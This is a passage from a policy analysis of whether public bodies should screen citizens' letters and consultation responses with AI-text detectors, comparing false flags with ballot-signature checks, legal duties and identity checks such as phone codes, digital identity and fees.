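A limit on the average error rate is easier to check than a limit for each group, because an office can estimate the average from its own old letters but rarely knows who is disabled or who writes in a second language. Group rates are also noisy. If a tester has 300 letters from each of 20 groups, and the true rate is 1% in all of them, there is still about an even chance that at least one group will show a rate above 2%. A tester who searches for the worst group afterwards will nearly always find one, so the office should name the groups in advance, choosing those that earlier tests or the law give reason to be concerned about.

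The office also can't set a gentler threshold for some people, because forgers could claim whatever status got them through, as they could with the tick box for accessibility aids. It can instead choose one threshold for everybody that keeps the error rate for the worst-affected named group under the limit. It can test this threshold on letters from outside its inbox, for instance by asking English classes and disability organisations for about 300 complaints from each group that their members wrote unaided.

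This takes more work than reading a vendor's accuracy page. But a detector can meet a limit on its average error rate while wrongly flagging the people least able to contest the result, if there are few enough of them. A public body would find that hard to justify.

### What ballot and petition checks tolerate

Public bodies already accept some errors of this kind. American election officials compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with one on file and can reject the ballot if they don't match. Officials rejected 584,463 of the 47,957,093 mail ballots cast in the 2024 general election, or 1.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024*. Non-matching signatures accounted for 40.7% of the rejections, or roughly 238,000 ballots, about 0.5% of those cast. MIT reports the same share and says another 10% of rejected ballots had no signature.

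The 0.5% counts rejections, and no one knows how many were mistakes, so a vendor could not defend its detector just by showing that it wrongly flags a smaller share of texts. In Washington State, which votes mostly by mail, auditors reviewed a random sample of more than 7,200 envelope signatures for the Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022). They concluded that officials had generally accepted and rejected ballots appropriately, and they agreed with 98% of the rejections they reviewed, The Spokesman-Review reported. If that held nationally, only about one ballot in 10,000 would be wrongly rejected for a signature mismatch.

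That is probably too optimistic. The auditors, who had taken the same training as the officials, judged whether two signatures looked alike. They didn't establish whether the voter had signed the envelope, and people's signatures change. Voters can "cure" a challenged ballot by confirming their signature, and they cured roughly 60% of signature challenges from 2020 to 2024, according to the University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026). Most challenges therefore hit genuine voters, some of whom had forgotten to sign. It is not known how many of the other 40% also involved genuine voters.

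The burden also falls unevenly across racial and language groups. Officials rejected less than 1% of Washington's ballots in 2020, but InvestigateWest's *Why does Washington state reject tens of thousands of ballots?* reports that they challenged 2.49% of Black voters and 0.63% of white voters. Cascade PBS (2021) reported that in eight counties with many Latino residents, Latino voters cast 17% of accepted ballots and 46% of rejected ones. Ballots in languages other than English were an estimated 47% more likely to be rejected, according to The Jolt News' *Less than one percent of ballots rejected in Thurston County in 2020*. For general elections from 2020 to 2024, University of Washington (2025) estimates that rejection rates for all causes, including late arrival, were 1.5% for Hispanic and Asian voters, 1.3% for Black voters and 0.9% for white voters.

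The auditors found no evidence of bias in the individual decisions, and they couldn't explain the gaps. An office that checked its flags one at a time might also find each one reasonable and never notice that some groups were flagged more often than others. That is another reason to limit the rate for each group.

Petition checks can tolerate some errors because a petition can lose valid names and still qualify, while a tenant who complains about damp has only one complaint to lose. In California, county officials check a statewide ballot petition by verifying a random 3% of its signatures or 500, whichever is more. If the sample suggests that the petition has more than 110% of the signatures it needs, it qualifies. Below 95% it fails, and in between officials check every signature. A wrongly rejected name in a 3% sample lowers the estimated total by about 33, but organisers collect extra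 signatures to allow for that, and they get a full count when the result is close.

Signature checks also test the relevant fact, which is whether the named person sent the ballot or signed the petition. Because an AI-text detector doesn't test that, a false positive rate that a county could defend for ballots may be too high for messages sent to a council.

Public offices already leave many messages unanswered without using any software. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites an audit in which around 40% of people who asked how to apply for public housing got no reply. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would add to the messages that offices ignore, though 1% is small by comparison, and some of the same people would be affected by both problems.

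### The US duty to consider comments

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, and courts expect agencies to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) leaves open whether computer-generated text counts as coming from the "interested persons" whom the law invites to comment. If a chatbot drafted a comment but a person decided to send it, the argument that no person commented looks weak.

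The legal risk therefore depends on what the lost comments contain. A court is unlikely to object if an agency loses 900 comments that all repeat a point it has already answered. But if the agency loses the only comment with test results on the valve, it may issue a rule that ignores a significant problem, and a court could send the rule back.

A screen that loses comments from some groups more than others could also lead an agency to breach its duty to consider comments. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many rulemaking cases, warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach that duty, in a passage quoted on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. The court had human summaries in mind, but a detector that removed many second-language writers' comments before staff wrote a summary could skew it too.

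The Brennan Center concluded in about 2023 that only a "highly accurate" screening tool would be likely to survive a legal challenge in rulemaking. It noted that OpenAI had withdrawn its AI-text classifier that July because of limited accuracy. Detectors have improved much since then, so accuracy is a weaker objection than it was. But the center's recommendation was narrower than screening for AI text. It wanted lawmakers to let agencies disregard submissions "shown to have been fraudulently transmitted" by bots or automated systems.

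Rather than discard comments they have identified as computer-generated, ACUS recommends that agencies flag them or store them separately, and note this in the docket. It also recommends that agencies state, when they publish the final rule, whether they removed any. ACUS adopted this advice 17 months before ChatGPT appeared. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substantive content" software generated, which doesn't cover a letter whose writer supplied the facts and let software phrase them.

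*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy. Agencies would keep a file on each tool's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and some updates would require a new public process. This is not current law, but tracking versions matters because an office that tested Pangram 3.3 on its old letters can't assume that Pangram 4 makes the same errors.

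### The right to petition and discrimination law

State and local bodies in the US have to follow their own procedural laws. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees* (1979) that it doesn't require officials to listen or respond, and reaffirmed this in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984). A city therefore probably wouldn't violate the petition clause just by ignoring flagged emails. Its legal risk would be much greater if it used the screen against one side of a debate, or if a flagged letter was a benefits appeal that the sender had a legal right to have decided properly.

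Disability law gives the people described earlier a stronger claim. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid state and local governments to use eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people from a public service, unless the criteria are necessary. Federal agencies have similar obligations under the Rehabilitation Act. However accurate the detector is, a rule against AI-written complaints would tend to screen out the woman with aphasia whose communication device writes her sentences. The council would have to explain why it needed the rule when it could phone her or a carer to check the facts. Courts have not tested this argument on AI-text detectors, but the words "tend to" help someone who can't produce statistics about thousands of other complainants.

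Second-language writers have less federal protection than they had two years ago. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, federal regulations under it also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that had an unequal effect without any intent to discriminate. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private people have been unable to sue over effects alone, so they depended on federal agencies to enforce those regulations. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. If a council's detector had a false positive rate of 5% for second-language writers and 0.5% for others, that would once have invited a federal investigation. Now the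 writers would generally need to show that the council meant to disadvantage them, which is nearly impossible when it bought the same software as everyone else. Some states, including California, have their own laws against unequal effects.

These changes don't alter the Americans with Disabilities Act, which is a separate statute. So an American office may face more legal risk for correctly flagging text from the communication device than for wrongly flagging the immigrant's own writing.

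### What Congress has proposed

The House passed a Comment Integrity and Management Act by voice vote in 2024 (LegiScan, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). A Senate committee approved an amended version that December (U.S. Congress, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024), but the bill never became law. Representative Clay Higgins introduced a new bill with the same name, H.R. 9643, in July 2026.

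The current text is a substitute from the committee's chairman, Comer (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643*. It would place these duties on federal agencies:

- When someone submits a comment online, the agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being is submitting it.
- It must work out, where practicable, whether the comment belongs to a mass campaign, and label it publicly if so.
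- Within a year it must adopt a policy on how it will post and consider computer-generated and mass comments, and then publish the policy.

The White House's budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have two years to recommend ways to identify computer-generated comments. The agencies' policies would be due a year before those recommendations.

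The text doesn't mention AI-text detectors, require agencies to look for AI-written comments or authorise them to discard any. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substance" was generated primarily by software rather than by a human being. The cleaner who told a chatbot about her deposit supplied the substance herself, so the definition arguably doesn't cover her comment, but a detector can't make that distinction.

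The bill provides that nothing in it affects how an agency considers mass comments, but it has no such clause for computer-generated ones. An agency could write a policy that gives computer-generated comments less weight, though it would still have to consider relevant comments under the Administrative Procedure Act. Comer's substitute also drops a provision in the introduced version, *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (Higgins, 2026), that would have let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies.

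The committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). According to Legis1, Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all those against. Higgins said he had changed the text to address the minority's concerns. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer said the law requires agencies "to consider all submitted views or data", which is hard to reconcile with discarding comments because of a detector score. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

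Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes any ban on using AI to write or edit comments but wants technology that can identify fake ones (Skerry, 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). The Biden administration took a similar view. Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, acknowledged that generative AI might help newcomers draft comments, and his office focused on whether a human was submitting them.

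### UK and EU duties

British courts judge consultations by four principles, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond, allow enough time, and take the responses conscientiously into account. Discarding flagged responses unread would conflict with the last principle. The body owes this duty to the people it consults, so removing responses that no real person sent wouldn't breach it. But a council would need to know whether a real person sent each flagged response, and a detector can't determine that.

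Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies in Great Britain must also have due regard to the need to avoid discrimination and make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In the most relevant case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the equality duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software had a racial or sex bias. The court did not accept as an excuse that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. A council that buys a detector based on the vendor's overall accuracy figure would be in much the same position. The Act also still prohibits practices that put an ethnic or national group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, unlike current federal policy in the US.

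In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Any law that allows such decisions must safeguard the person's interests. Rejecting a housing complaint might well count as significant, but leaving one comment out of a consultation with 10,000 responses probably wouldn't.

Having an officer make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply if an officer nearly always follows the detector. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version but kept people's rights to an explanation,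 to human intervention and to contest the decision.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

In principle, even a mediocre reviewer can make flags much more reliable. Suppose an officer reads all 1,971 flagged comments without seeing the scores and correctly judges 70% of the AI-written ones and 70% of the human-written ones. He upholds 1,260 correct flags and 51 false ones, so 96% of the flags he upholds are correct, compared with 91.3% of all flags. If AI wrote only 1% of the comments, the same officer would raise the figure from 49% to 69%, which still fails the 90% test.

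That calculation assumes the officer judges independently, which he probably won't. If he sees a score of 0.97 before he reads the letter, he may look for reasons to agree with it. In Orion Newby's case, Adelphi University followed Turnitin's score and ignored two detectors that disagreed. Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the software, as with the autistic tenant's numbered paragraphs.

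People's ability to recognise AI text varies widely, and regular chatbot users seem to be better at it. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 35,000 emails, half written by people and half by GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds equally often. On the other three, they answered AI emails less often, but by only 2% on average. Reply rates are an imperfect measure of detection, since an office might answer an email it suspected was written by a machine. But GPT-3 wrote much worse than today's chatbots, so a caseworker in 2026 would have fewer clumsy sentences to notice.

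Washington's ballots show how much trained reviewers can differ even when they have a reference to check against. The voter's county was the factor most strongly linked to rejection, and the auditors found that counties with low rejection rates seemed more willing to accept less conclusive signatures. Franklin County rejected 1.5% of ballots and Columbia County 0.04%, InvestigateWest reports. Columbia is so small that a single ballot can move its rate, but the gap is still large for officials applying the same state rules.

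Reviewing authorship is also a poor use of the officer's time. At three minutes each, checking 1,971 flagged comments takes almost 99 hours, and he has to read every one, which is the work the screen was supposed to save. If he spent those hours finding out whether each person exists and what they are asking for, he could keep comments from real people who used AI as well as from people who were falsely flagged.

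### Who would appeal

An appeal can only help people who know their submission was flagged. In many offices a flagged letter would go unanswered, and the tenant would assume the council was slow. Under ACUS's recommendations, a federal agency could note the flag in the docket without contacting the commenter.

Mail ballots suggest how well notice works under good conditions, since officials tell voters how to fix a challenged signature and those voters have already made the effort to vote. The Election Assistance Commission, or EAC (2025), counted more than 585,000 mail ballots that entered the cure process nationwide in 2024, and voters fixed more than half of them. In Washington, about 40% of challenged ballots were never fixed. Cascade PBS reported that officials there challenged Latino voters' signatures more often and that those voters also fixed them less often, so the remedy widened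 the gap between them and other voters.

Courts may be satisfied with reasonable notice even when people say they were wrongly flagged. Fortune (2024) reported that after a close council race on Maui, six voters declared that officials had wrongly found their signatures deficient. Hawaii's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result and found that the clerk had given voters reasonable notice.

A message from a public office about a comment someone sent weeks ago would probably get a lower reply rate than a ballot notice. The South Coast air agency got five replies from 172 people, though some of the others may never have written to it. In the docket where half the AI text came from real people, the agency would have to contact 1,071 real people whose comments it had flagged. If they answered at the Washington rate, about 430 would still lose their comments, and at the South Coast rate about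 1,040 would. With each real loss weighted at nine, discarding the comments of people who didn't reply would be justified only if more than 90% of the real people answered.

The question the office asks flagged senders also matters. Few people can prove that they wrote a letter, but a woman whose letter was wrongly flagged and the cleaner who used a chatbot can both confirm in a minute that they sent their letters and meant them.

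## Alternatives that check the person

An office that wants to know whether a real person sent a letter can ask for proof when the letter arrives, without scoring the text. Any such check adds friction, meaning it makes submitting harder, whether through a fee, an identity check or an extra step. Everyone who writes to the office has to get through the check, whereas a detector mostly affects the people it flags.

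Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible AI-driven surges, and governments had added friction in 14 of them. The researchers expect friction to work, as it has in earlier surges, and an office can introduce it quickly. They also warn that it puts off poorer people and people who struggle with computers more than others. None of these checks depends on the wording of a letter, so they don't prevent machine drafting, and the cleaner who had a chatbot write about her deposit can pass them as easily as someone who wrote every word herself.

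### Email confirmation

The least demanding check is an emailed confirmation link. A tenant fills in a web form with her email address, and her complaint counts only once she clicks the link. The UK Parliament's petitions site handles signatures this way.

Email confirmation stops a forger who enters a stranger's real email address, because the link goes to the stranger. But a firm can enter a real person's name with an address that it controls, and anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of addresses on it. Confirmation therefore only partly prevents the use of other people's names, and does little to stop one sender from posing as many. It also shuts out people who have no email and people whose link lands in the spam folder. If a volunteer files for six neighbours from her own address, the form may accept only one of the submissions.

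It matters when the office asks people to confirm that they wrote. The South Coast air agency contacted 172 people after emails arrived in their names, and 167 didn't answer. Suppose half the names in a batch are genuine, and 5% of the genuine writers answer, compared with 1% of the people whose names a firm used without permission. Then 49% of the people who don't answer are genuine, so the office learns almost nothing from their silence. If 90% of the genuine writers and 10% of the others answered, only 10% of the silent people would be genuine, and excluding them would be much easier to defend.

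The replies themselves are more useful. At the South Coast reply rate, writing to all 20,000 addresses would have produced about 580 replies. That is enough to show whether disowned letters were common, but not their exact share, because people angry about a forged letter may be more likely to reply.

A link sent while the tenant is still at her screen should get far more clicks. Campaign supporters are harder to reach because they press a button on an advocacy group's page and may not recognise a message from an air-quality agency an hour later.

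### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out every square with a traffic light. It was a reasonable defence against one person running a script. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify human visitors, and a firm that can't automate them can pay people to solve them.

As of 2026, AI models can pass CAPTCHAs that shut out some disabled residents. A blind resident can't pick out traffic lights in an image, and the audio version doesn't help someone who is also hard of hearing. People with a tremor or an intellectual disability may run out of attempts.

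### Phone codes and address validation

The office can text a code to the sender's mobile, and the sender types it into the form. A firm that invents 400 residents would then need 400 phone numbers, which it can rent, though they cost more than email addresses. The check does little to stop a firm from using a real person's name unless the office already knows that person's number. It also shuts out people with no mobile and is risky for a woman whose partner reads her texts.

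In address validation, software usually compares the address on the form with a postal database. This catches carelessly made-up addresses, but a forger can copy real ones from a mailing list. An office can also send a code to the address by post, which is slower and much harder to fake. Both methods cause trouble for people who live in hostels, on boats or in buildings too new for the database, and for people who have fled a violent home and don't want to write down where they are.

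### The US consumer complaint portal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose complaints supplied the best evidence on AI-assisted letters, adopted phone codes in 2026 and plans to add address validation. The number of complaints it received about credit reports rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025.

The CFPB says it made the changes because credit repair firms use the portal as a business tool, influencers urge their followers to complain, AI tools act on people's behalf, and new companies dispute accurate debts to raise their customers' credit scores. The agency says this abuse delays genuine complaints and makes its data a poor guide to what consumers experience.

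The CFPB made the changes in two rounds. On 4 February it put three extra pages before the complaint form, with a warning in capital letters that people must first dispute errors with the credit bureau, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* adds that people must wait until the dispute is over or 45 days have passed, and attest that they are telling the truth and have already disputed the error. If the bureau reports that no dispute came first, the CFPB stops processing the complaint, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*.

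The second round followed on 24 June (Orrick, *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system*, 2026). Anyone who creates an online account now has to verify an email address and a mobile number. People who file for someone else have to say so.

Industry groups had asked for much of this. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, wanted the warning and the phone codes, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. A lenders' association said the portal had little or no quality control, so its members spent resources answering complaints with no basis in fact, according to Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises financial companies, said real disputes were getting lost among boilerplate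 ones, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

That argument has some force, since nearly half of the published complaints in the analysis described earlier were copies of another complaint. But a phone code mostly affects people who pretend to be someone else. A woman who pastes a template because an influencer told her to will pass the check, because she is a real person with a phone.

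The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected to requiring both a phone and an email address. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, it also criticised the CFPB for not explaining how it would tell abuse from a legitimate grievance. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, told National Mortgage News that the extra hurdles would deter genuine complaints without doing much about frivolous ones. According to the same article, many older people file on shared devices or with help from relatives.

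People without a mobile may still be able to complain another way. In May the CFPB was taking complaints by phone and post as well as online, according to WTOP. The CFPB said in June that it was still working on instructions for two groups of helpers, military spouses and adults who file for ageing parents, although the new disclosure rule already applied to them.

#### The rule about disputing first

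People complaining about a mortgage also have to click through the warnings about credit reports, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026). In the same statement, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center says that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to go to the credit bureaus first. The CFPB relies on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets out how people dispute errors directly with the bureaus.

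Based on the agency's own figures, the rule could have stopped roughly 640,000 complaints in 2025. The agency sent companies about 5.3 million credit-reporting complaints that year, and in 88% of them people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company (CFPB). The other 12% make up the estimate. The true number could be higher, because companies and consumers report different rates of earlier contact, and the CFPB now acts on what the credit bureau tells it. An AI-text screen might have flagged a similar number that year, about 650,000, but the dispute rule is milder because someone who obeys it can return after 45 days.

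Going to the credit bureau first may achieve little. ProPublica's *Credit Bureaus Are Leaving More Mistakes on Frustrated Consumers’ Reports* (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. A Colorado accountant spent almost a year asking all three bureaus to remove a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband.

Companies can also return a complaint without a proper answer if they suspect fraud. They returned about 469,800 for this reason in 2025, and one national credit bureau returned more than 90% of these (CFPB). The three national bureaus keep files on largely the same people, so that bureau more likely used a much looser test than attracted nearly all the fraud. The bureau was deciding whether complaints about itself were genuine. The CFPB is now considering letting companies also return complaints from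 users who appear to be abusing the process.

#### What happened to filings

American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, an outside tally of the CFPB's public database, shows 541,194 complaints in January 2026 and 496,920 in February, when the warnings appeared. Because February has three fewer days, the daily average rose slightly, from about 17,500 to 17,700. By May it was about 21,400.

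The warnings evidently didn't reduce the total, but they may still have put off many people with real problems. If 100,000 of January's complaints came from people acting on their own and the warnings stopped 30% of them, the total would fall by less than 6%. Growth in complaints from credit repair firms, which have the most practice at clicking through warnings, could easily hide that drop.

There is less evidence on the phone codes. No national total was found for the months after June. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Complaints* reports that complaints about lending rose in the third quarter in every category except student loans, but lending accounts for only about 1% of the complaints the CFPB receives. In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, complaints rose 29% over a year while the number of people who got relief fell 17%, according to News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts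 hit tri-state consumers* (2026). The national total had risen 60% in the year to May, so growth may have slowed after the codes arrived, but three states are too few to show that, and the CFPB was also losing staff and funding.

### Blocking by internet address

Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Schmitz and colleagues include Japan's consultations on its energy strategy among their cases. Blocking is quick and can stop a flood of submissions from one machine, including those from a single sender posing as many people.

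But many people can share one connection. Everyone in a library usually appears under the same address, and mobile networks often put many customers behind one. A firm can avoid a limit by renting thousands of addresses, but someone on a library computer can't change theirs. Consumer groups raised this objection when the credit bureaus' trade group asked the CFPB to limit complaints from a single address. Kaplan added shelters and legal aid offices to the examples, and made a similar point about a limit per phone number, which would force adults who share a phone to choose who gets to complain. Neither limit is among the changes the CFPB announced in June.

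Schmitz and colleagues give no figure for how many Japanese residents the blocking shut out. The authorities would struggle to count them, because people who can't submit a response usually leave no name.

### Digital identity

Many governments issue a digital identity, an online account that a person gets after proving who they are, usually with official documents. If a council accepts responses only through such accounts, a firm can't invent 400 residents, and it can't use a real person's name without getting into that person's account. The council can also limit each person to one response per consultation. Of the checks that work online, this is the strongest against the use of other people's names and one sender posing as many. It doesn't help with very long responses from real people, such as a 160-page objection from a neighbour.

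Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most exposed to floods of submissions. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies a lot. It can make filing easier for people who have an account, because the form can fill in their details.

Identity checks shut out the people the state finds hardest to identify, including migrants without the right papers, people sleeping rough who have lost their documents, and people whose passport no longer matches the name they use. Someone may be entitled to complain about damp and still not qualify for an account. Helpers also need a lawful way to act for someone else. If a father gives his daughter his password so that she can report that a carer didn't come, she may also be able to open his tax and medical records. A better system would let him appoint her for that one task.

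### Proving that someone is one person, without a name

A personhood credential is meant to prove that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential, without revealing who they are. Suppose a post office checks a woman's documents and confirms that it hasn't given her a credential before. It then certifies a secret number that her phone has created, without seeing the number.

When she responds to a consultation on a bypass, her phone combines the secret with the name of the consultation and produces a code, say 7Q4K. It also produces a mathematical proof that the code came from a certified secret. The council can check the proof but can't work out the secret or her name from it. If she responds again, her phone produces the same code, and the council rejects the duplicate. For a consultation on library hours, her phone produces a different code, and the council can't tell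 that both codes came from her.

Anonymous credentials work well against one sender posing as many, and forgers have no use for other people's names when responses don't carry names. They don't stop a firm from paying 300 residents to lend their credentials. A response can also still identify its writer by what it says, for example if she mentions using a wheelchair and is the only wheelchair user on her lane. If the post office issuing the credentials insists on a passport, they shut out the same people as a digital identity does. It could accept other evidence, such as a letter from a doctor or a shelter, but that would give forgers more ways to get credentials. No case turned up of a public body using such credentials for comments or complaints.

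### Fees

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, in which people ask to see official documents, because of a wave of AI-generated requests (Schmitz and colleagues). A fee directly discourages sending requests in bulk and makes it expensive to send them under many invented names.

The fake comments on net neutrality show how high a fee would have to be to stop a paid campaign. The broadband companies' campaign paid about 50 cents each for 8.5 million comments. With a $1 fee on top, the same money would still have bought about 2.8 million. A $30 fee would have added $255 million to the cost and surely ended the campaign, but it would also have deterred most people from commenting. The $1 fee would probably have stopped the student who submitted 7.7 million comments by himself, since he would have had to pay $7.7 million.

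Even a small fee may deter a tenant on benefits from writing. An office can waive it for people on low incomes, but then they have to prove their income, which is another check. If people pay by card, the office also learns who paid. In many jurisdictions it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare, so a fee may not be an option for the services where a flood of submissions would do the most harm.

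### Attendance in person

Software can't yet attend a council meeting in person, so attendance is evidence that a commenter is human. The South Coast board had much less reason to doubt the people who joined its meeting than the senders of the 20,000 emails. Attendance also limits how much each person can submit, since a speaker can't present 160 pages in three minutes.

Even so, a sponsor can pay people to show up in person. In New Orleans, a firm working on the power company Entergy's campaign for a new gas plant hired actors to attend council hearings in support of the plant.

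Requiring people to attend in person would shut out far more people than any of the online checks. A cleaner who works nights would lose sleep or wages to attend. Carers may have nobody to take over, and people who live far from the office would have to pay for the journey. A man who can write a good letter may be unable to speak in public because of a stammer. Someone without secure immigration status may be unwilling to enter a government building.

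### Anonymity

Most of the stronger checks require a name, and some people have good reasons not to give one. A warehouse worker who tells a regulator how hot the building gets may lose her job if her employer finds the comment. The US government's comment site lets people submit anonymously.

How much an office loses by allowing anonymity depends on what it needs from the submission. An engineer who submits test results on a valve can stay anonymous, but if she offers only her own experience, a name and an employer would help staff decide whether to believe her. If the office publishes the percentage of responses for or against something, it needs to know that each response came from a different person, which a credential could establish without names. A complaint about damp can't be fully anonymous, because the council has to know which flat to visit, and the landlord will probably guess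 who wrote it.

An office that promises to keep names private may be legally required to release them. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that Washington State could generally release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. Signers could still ask for an exemption by showing that they would probably face threats, harassment or reprisals. A migrant may also fear that the office will pass her details to immigration officials, and she has no way to check. The safest course is to collect only the information the office needs to act on the submission.

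Allowing anonymity also makes life easier for forgers, which matters most in consultations that publish percentages.

### Checks and false flags compared

In the version of the earlier 20,000-comment docket where real people sent half of the AI-written comments, 19,000 comments were genuine. Discarding every flagged comment lost 1,071 of those, including 900 from people who had used AI. The table compares that loss with the losses from checks that wrongly exclude different shares of real people. The shares are invented, except for the last two, which draw on evidence discussed below.

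| What the agency does | Real people shut out |
|---|---|
| Discards flagged comments, as in the earlier example | 1,071 |
| Discards flagged comments, using a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate | 918 |
| Checks everyone, and 1% of real people give up | 190 |
| Checks everyone, and 10% give up | 1,900 |
| Checks everyone, and 25% give up | 4,750 |
| Checks only a suspicious batch with 1,000 real people in it, and 40% don't respond | 400 |

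If more than about 5.6% of people give up on a check that everyone must complete, the check shuts out more people than the detector does. Among people who wrote their own comments, the detector wrongly flags between 18 and 171, fewer than nearly any universal check would shut out. The main reason to check the person is therefore to avoid shutting out people who really did use AI. A check can also catch forgeries that humans wrote.

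Nobody seems to have measured how many people abandon a comment or complaint because of a phone code or a login. The closest figure comes from Boston, which made reporting easier by introducing an app for requesting city services. Reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. If all of that increase came from people who would stop reporting without the app, removing it would lose a quarter of the reports. An extra code is a smaller obstacle than having no app, so 25% is probably too high for most checks. The 40% in the last row is the share of challenged mail ballots that Washington voters never fixed.

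An agency shuts out fewer people when it checks only the senders of batches that already look suspicious, such as hundreds of messages from one sending address. A warehouse worker who wrote separately then doesn't have to prove anything.

People also experience the two kinds of exclusion differently. A man who can't get past a phone code knows his complaint hasn't gone through, and he can ring the office or ask a neighbour to help. A tenant whose flagged letter the council has set aside thinks someone is reading it. But the council still has her letter and could go back to it, while a man who gives up at the phone code may leave no record.

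An office can measure part of that loss by counting how many people begin the form, how many ask for a code and how many enter it. The CFPB did not publish any of these counts when it announced its phone codes.

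## Alternatives that change how submissions are handled

An office can also change how its staff sort, read and count letters without asking anything more of the people who write them. Because this adds no form, nobody gives up halfway through one, though staff can still overlook what someone wrote.

### Grouping copies of the same letter

Text matching, mentioned earlier as a way to find repeated form letters, works like this:

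1. It cuts each letter into overlapping fragments, such as every run of three words. "My flat has black mould in the bedroom" gives six: "my flat has", "flat has black" and so on.
2. It compares the fragments. A neighbour's "My flat has black mould in the kitchen" shares five of them. The two sentences contain seven different fragments between them, so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.
3. It groups letters whose overlap is above a set level.
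4. An officer reads one letter from each group and records how many letters the group holds.

Overlap is much higher in longer texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter lowers it only to 0.97.

Comparing every pair is slow, because 20,000 letters make nearly 200 million pairs, so *DOCKET* used a shortcut called MinHash. It turns a letter's fragments into scrambled numbers, keeps the smallest, and repeats this with, say, 100 different scrambling rules. Under each rule, the chance that two letters have the same smallest number equals their overlap, so the two mould sentences would match on about 71 of the 100 rules.

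Grouping 10.79 million comments by similarity with MinHash produced 7.94 million groups. The largest held about 98,000 near-identical comments on a 2017 review of national monuments. Only 424 groups had 1,000 or more members, but they held a fifth of all comments. Reading one comment per group would cut the reading by about a quarter, mostly in a few dockets that attracted big campaigns.

Grouping near-identical submissions can hide a sentence that one person added. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* treated two comments as near-duplicates if they were more than 90% alike, character by character. Suppose a tenants' union's letter is 600 characters long and one member adds "My boiler sets off the carbon monoxide alarm every night." Her letter is still 95% like the original, so it joins the group, and an officer who reads a different copy never sees her sentence. The researchers could check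 all 47 of their near-duplicate pairs by hand, but an office with 5,000 copies can't.

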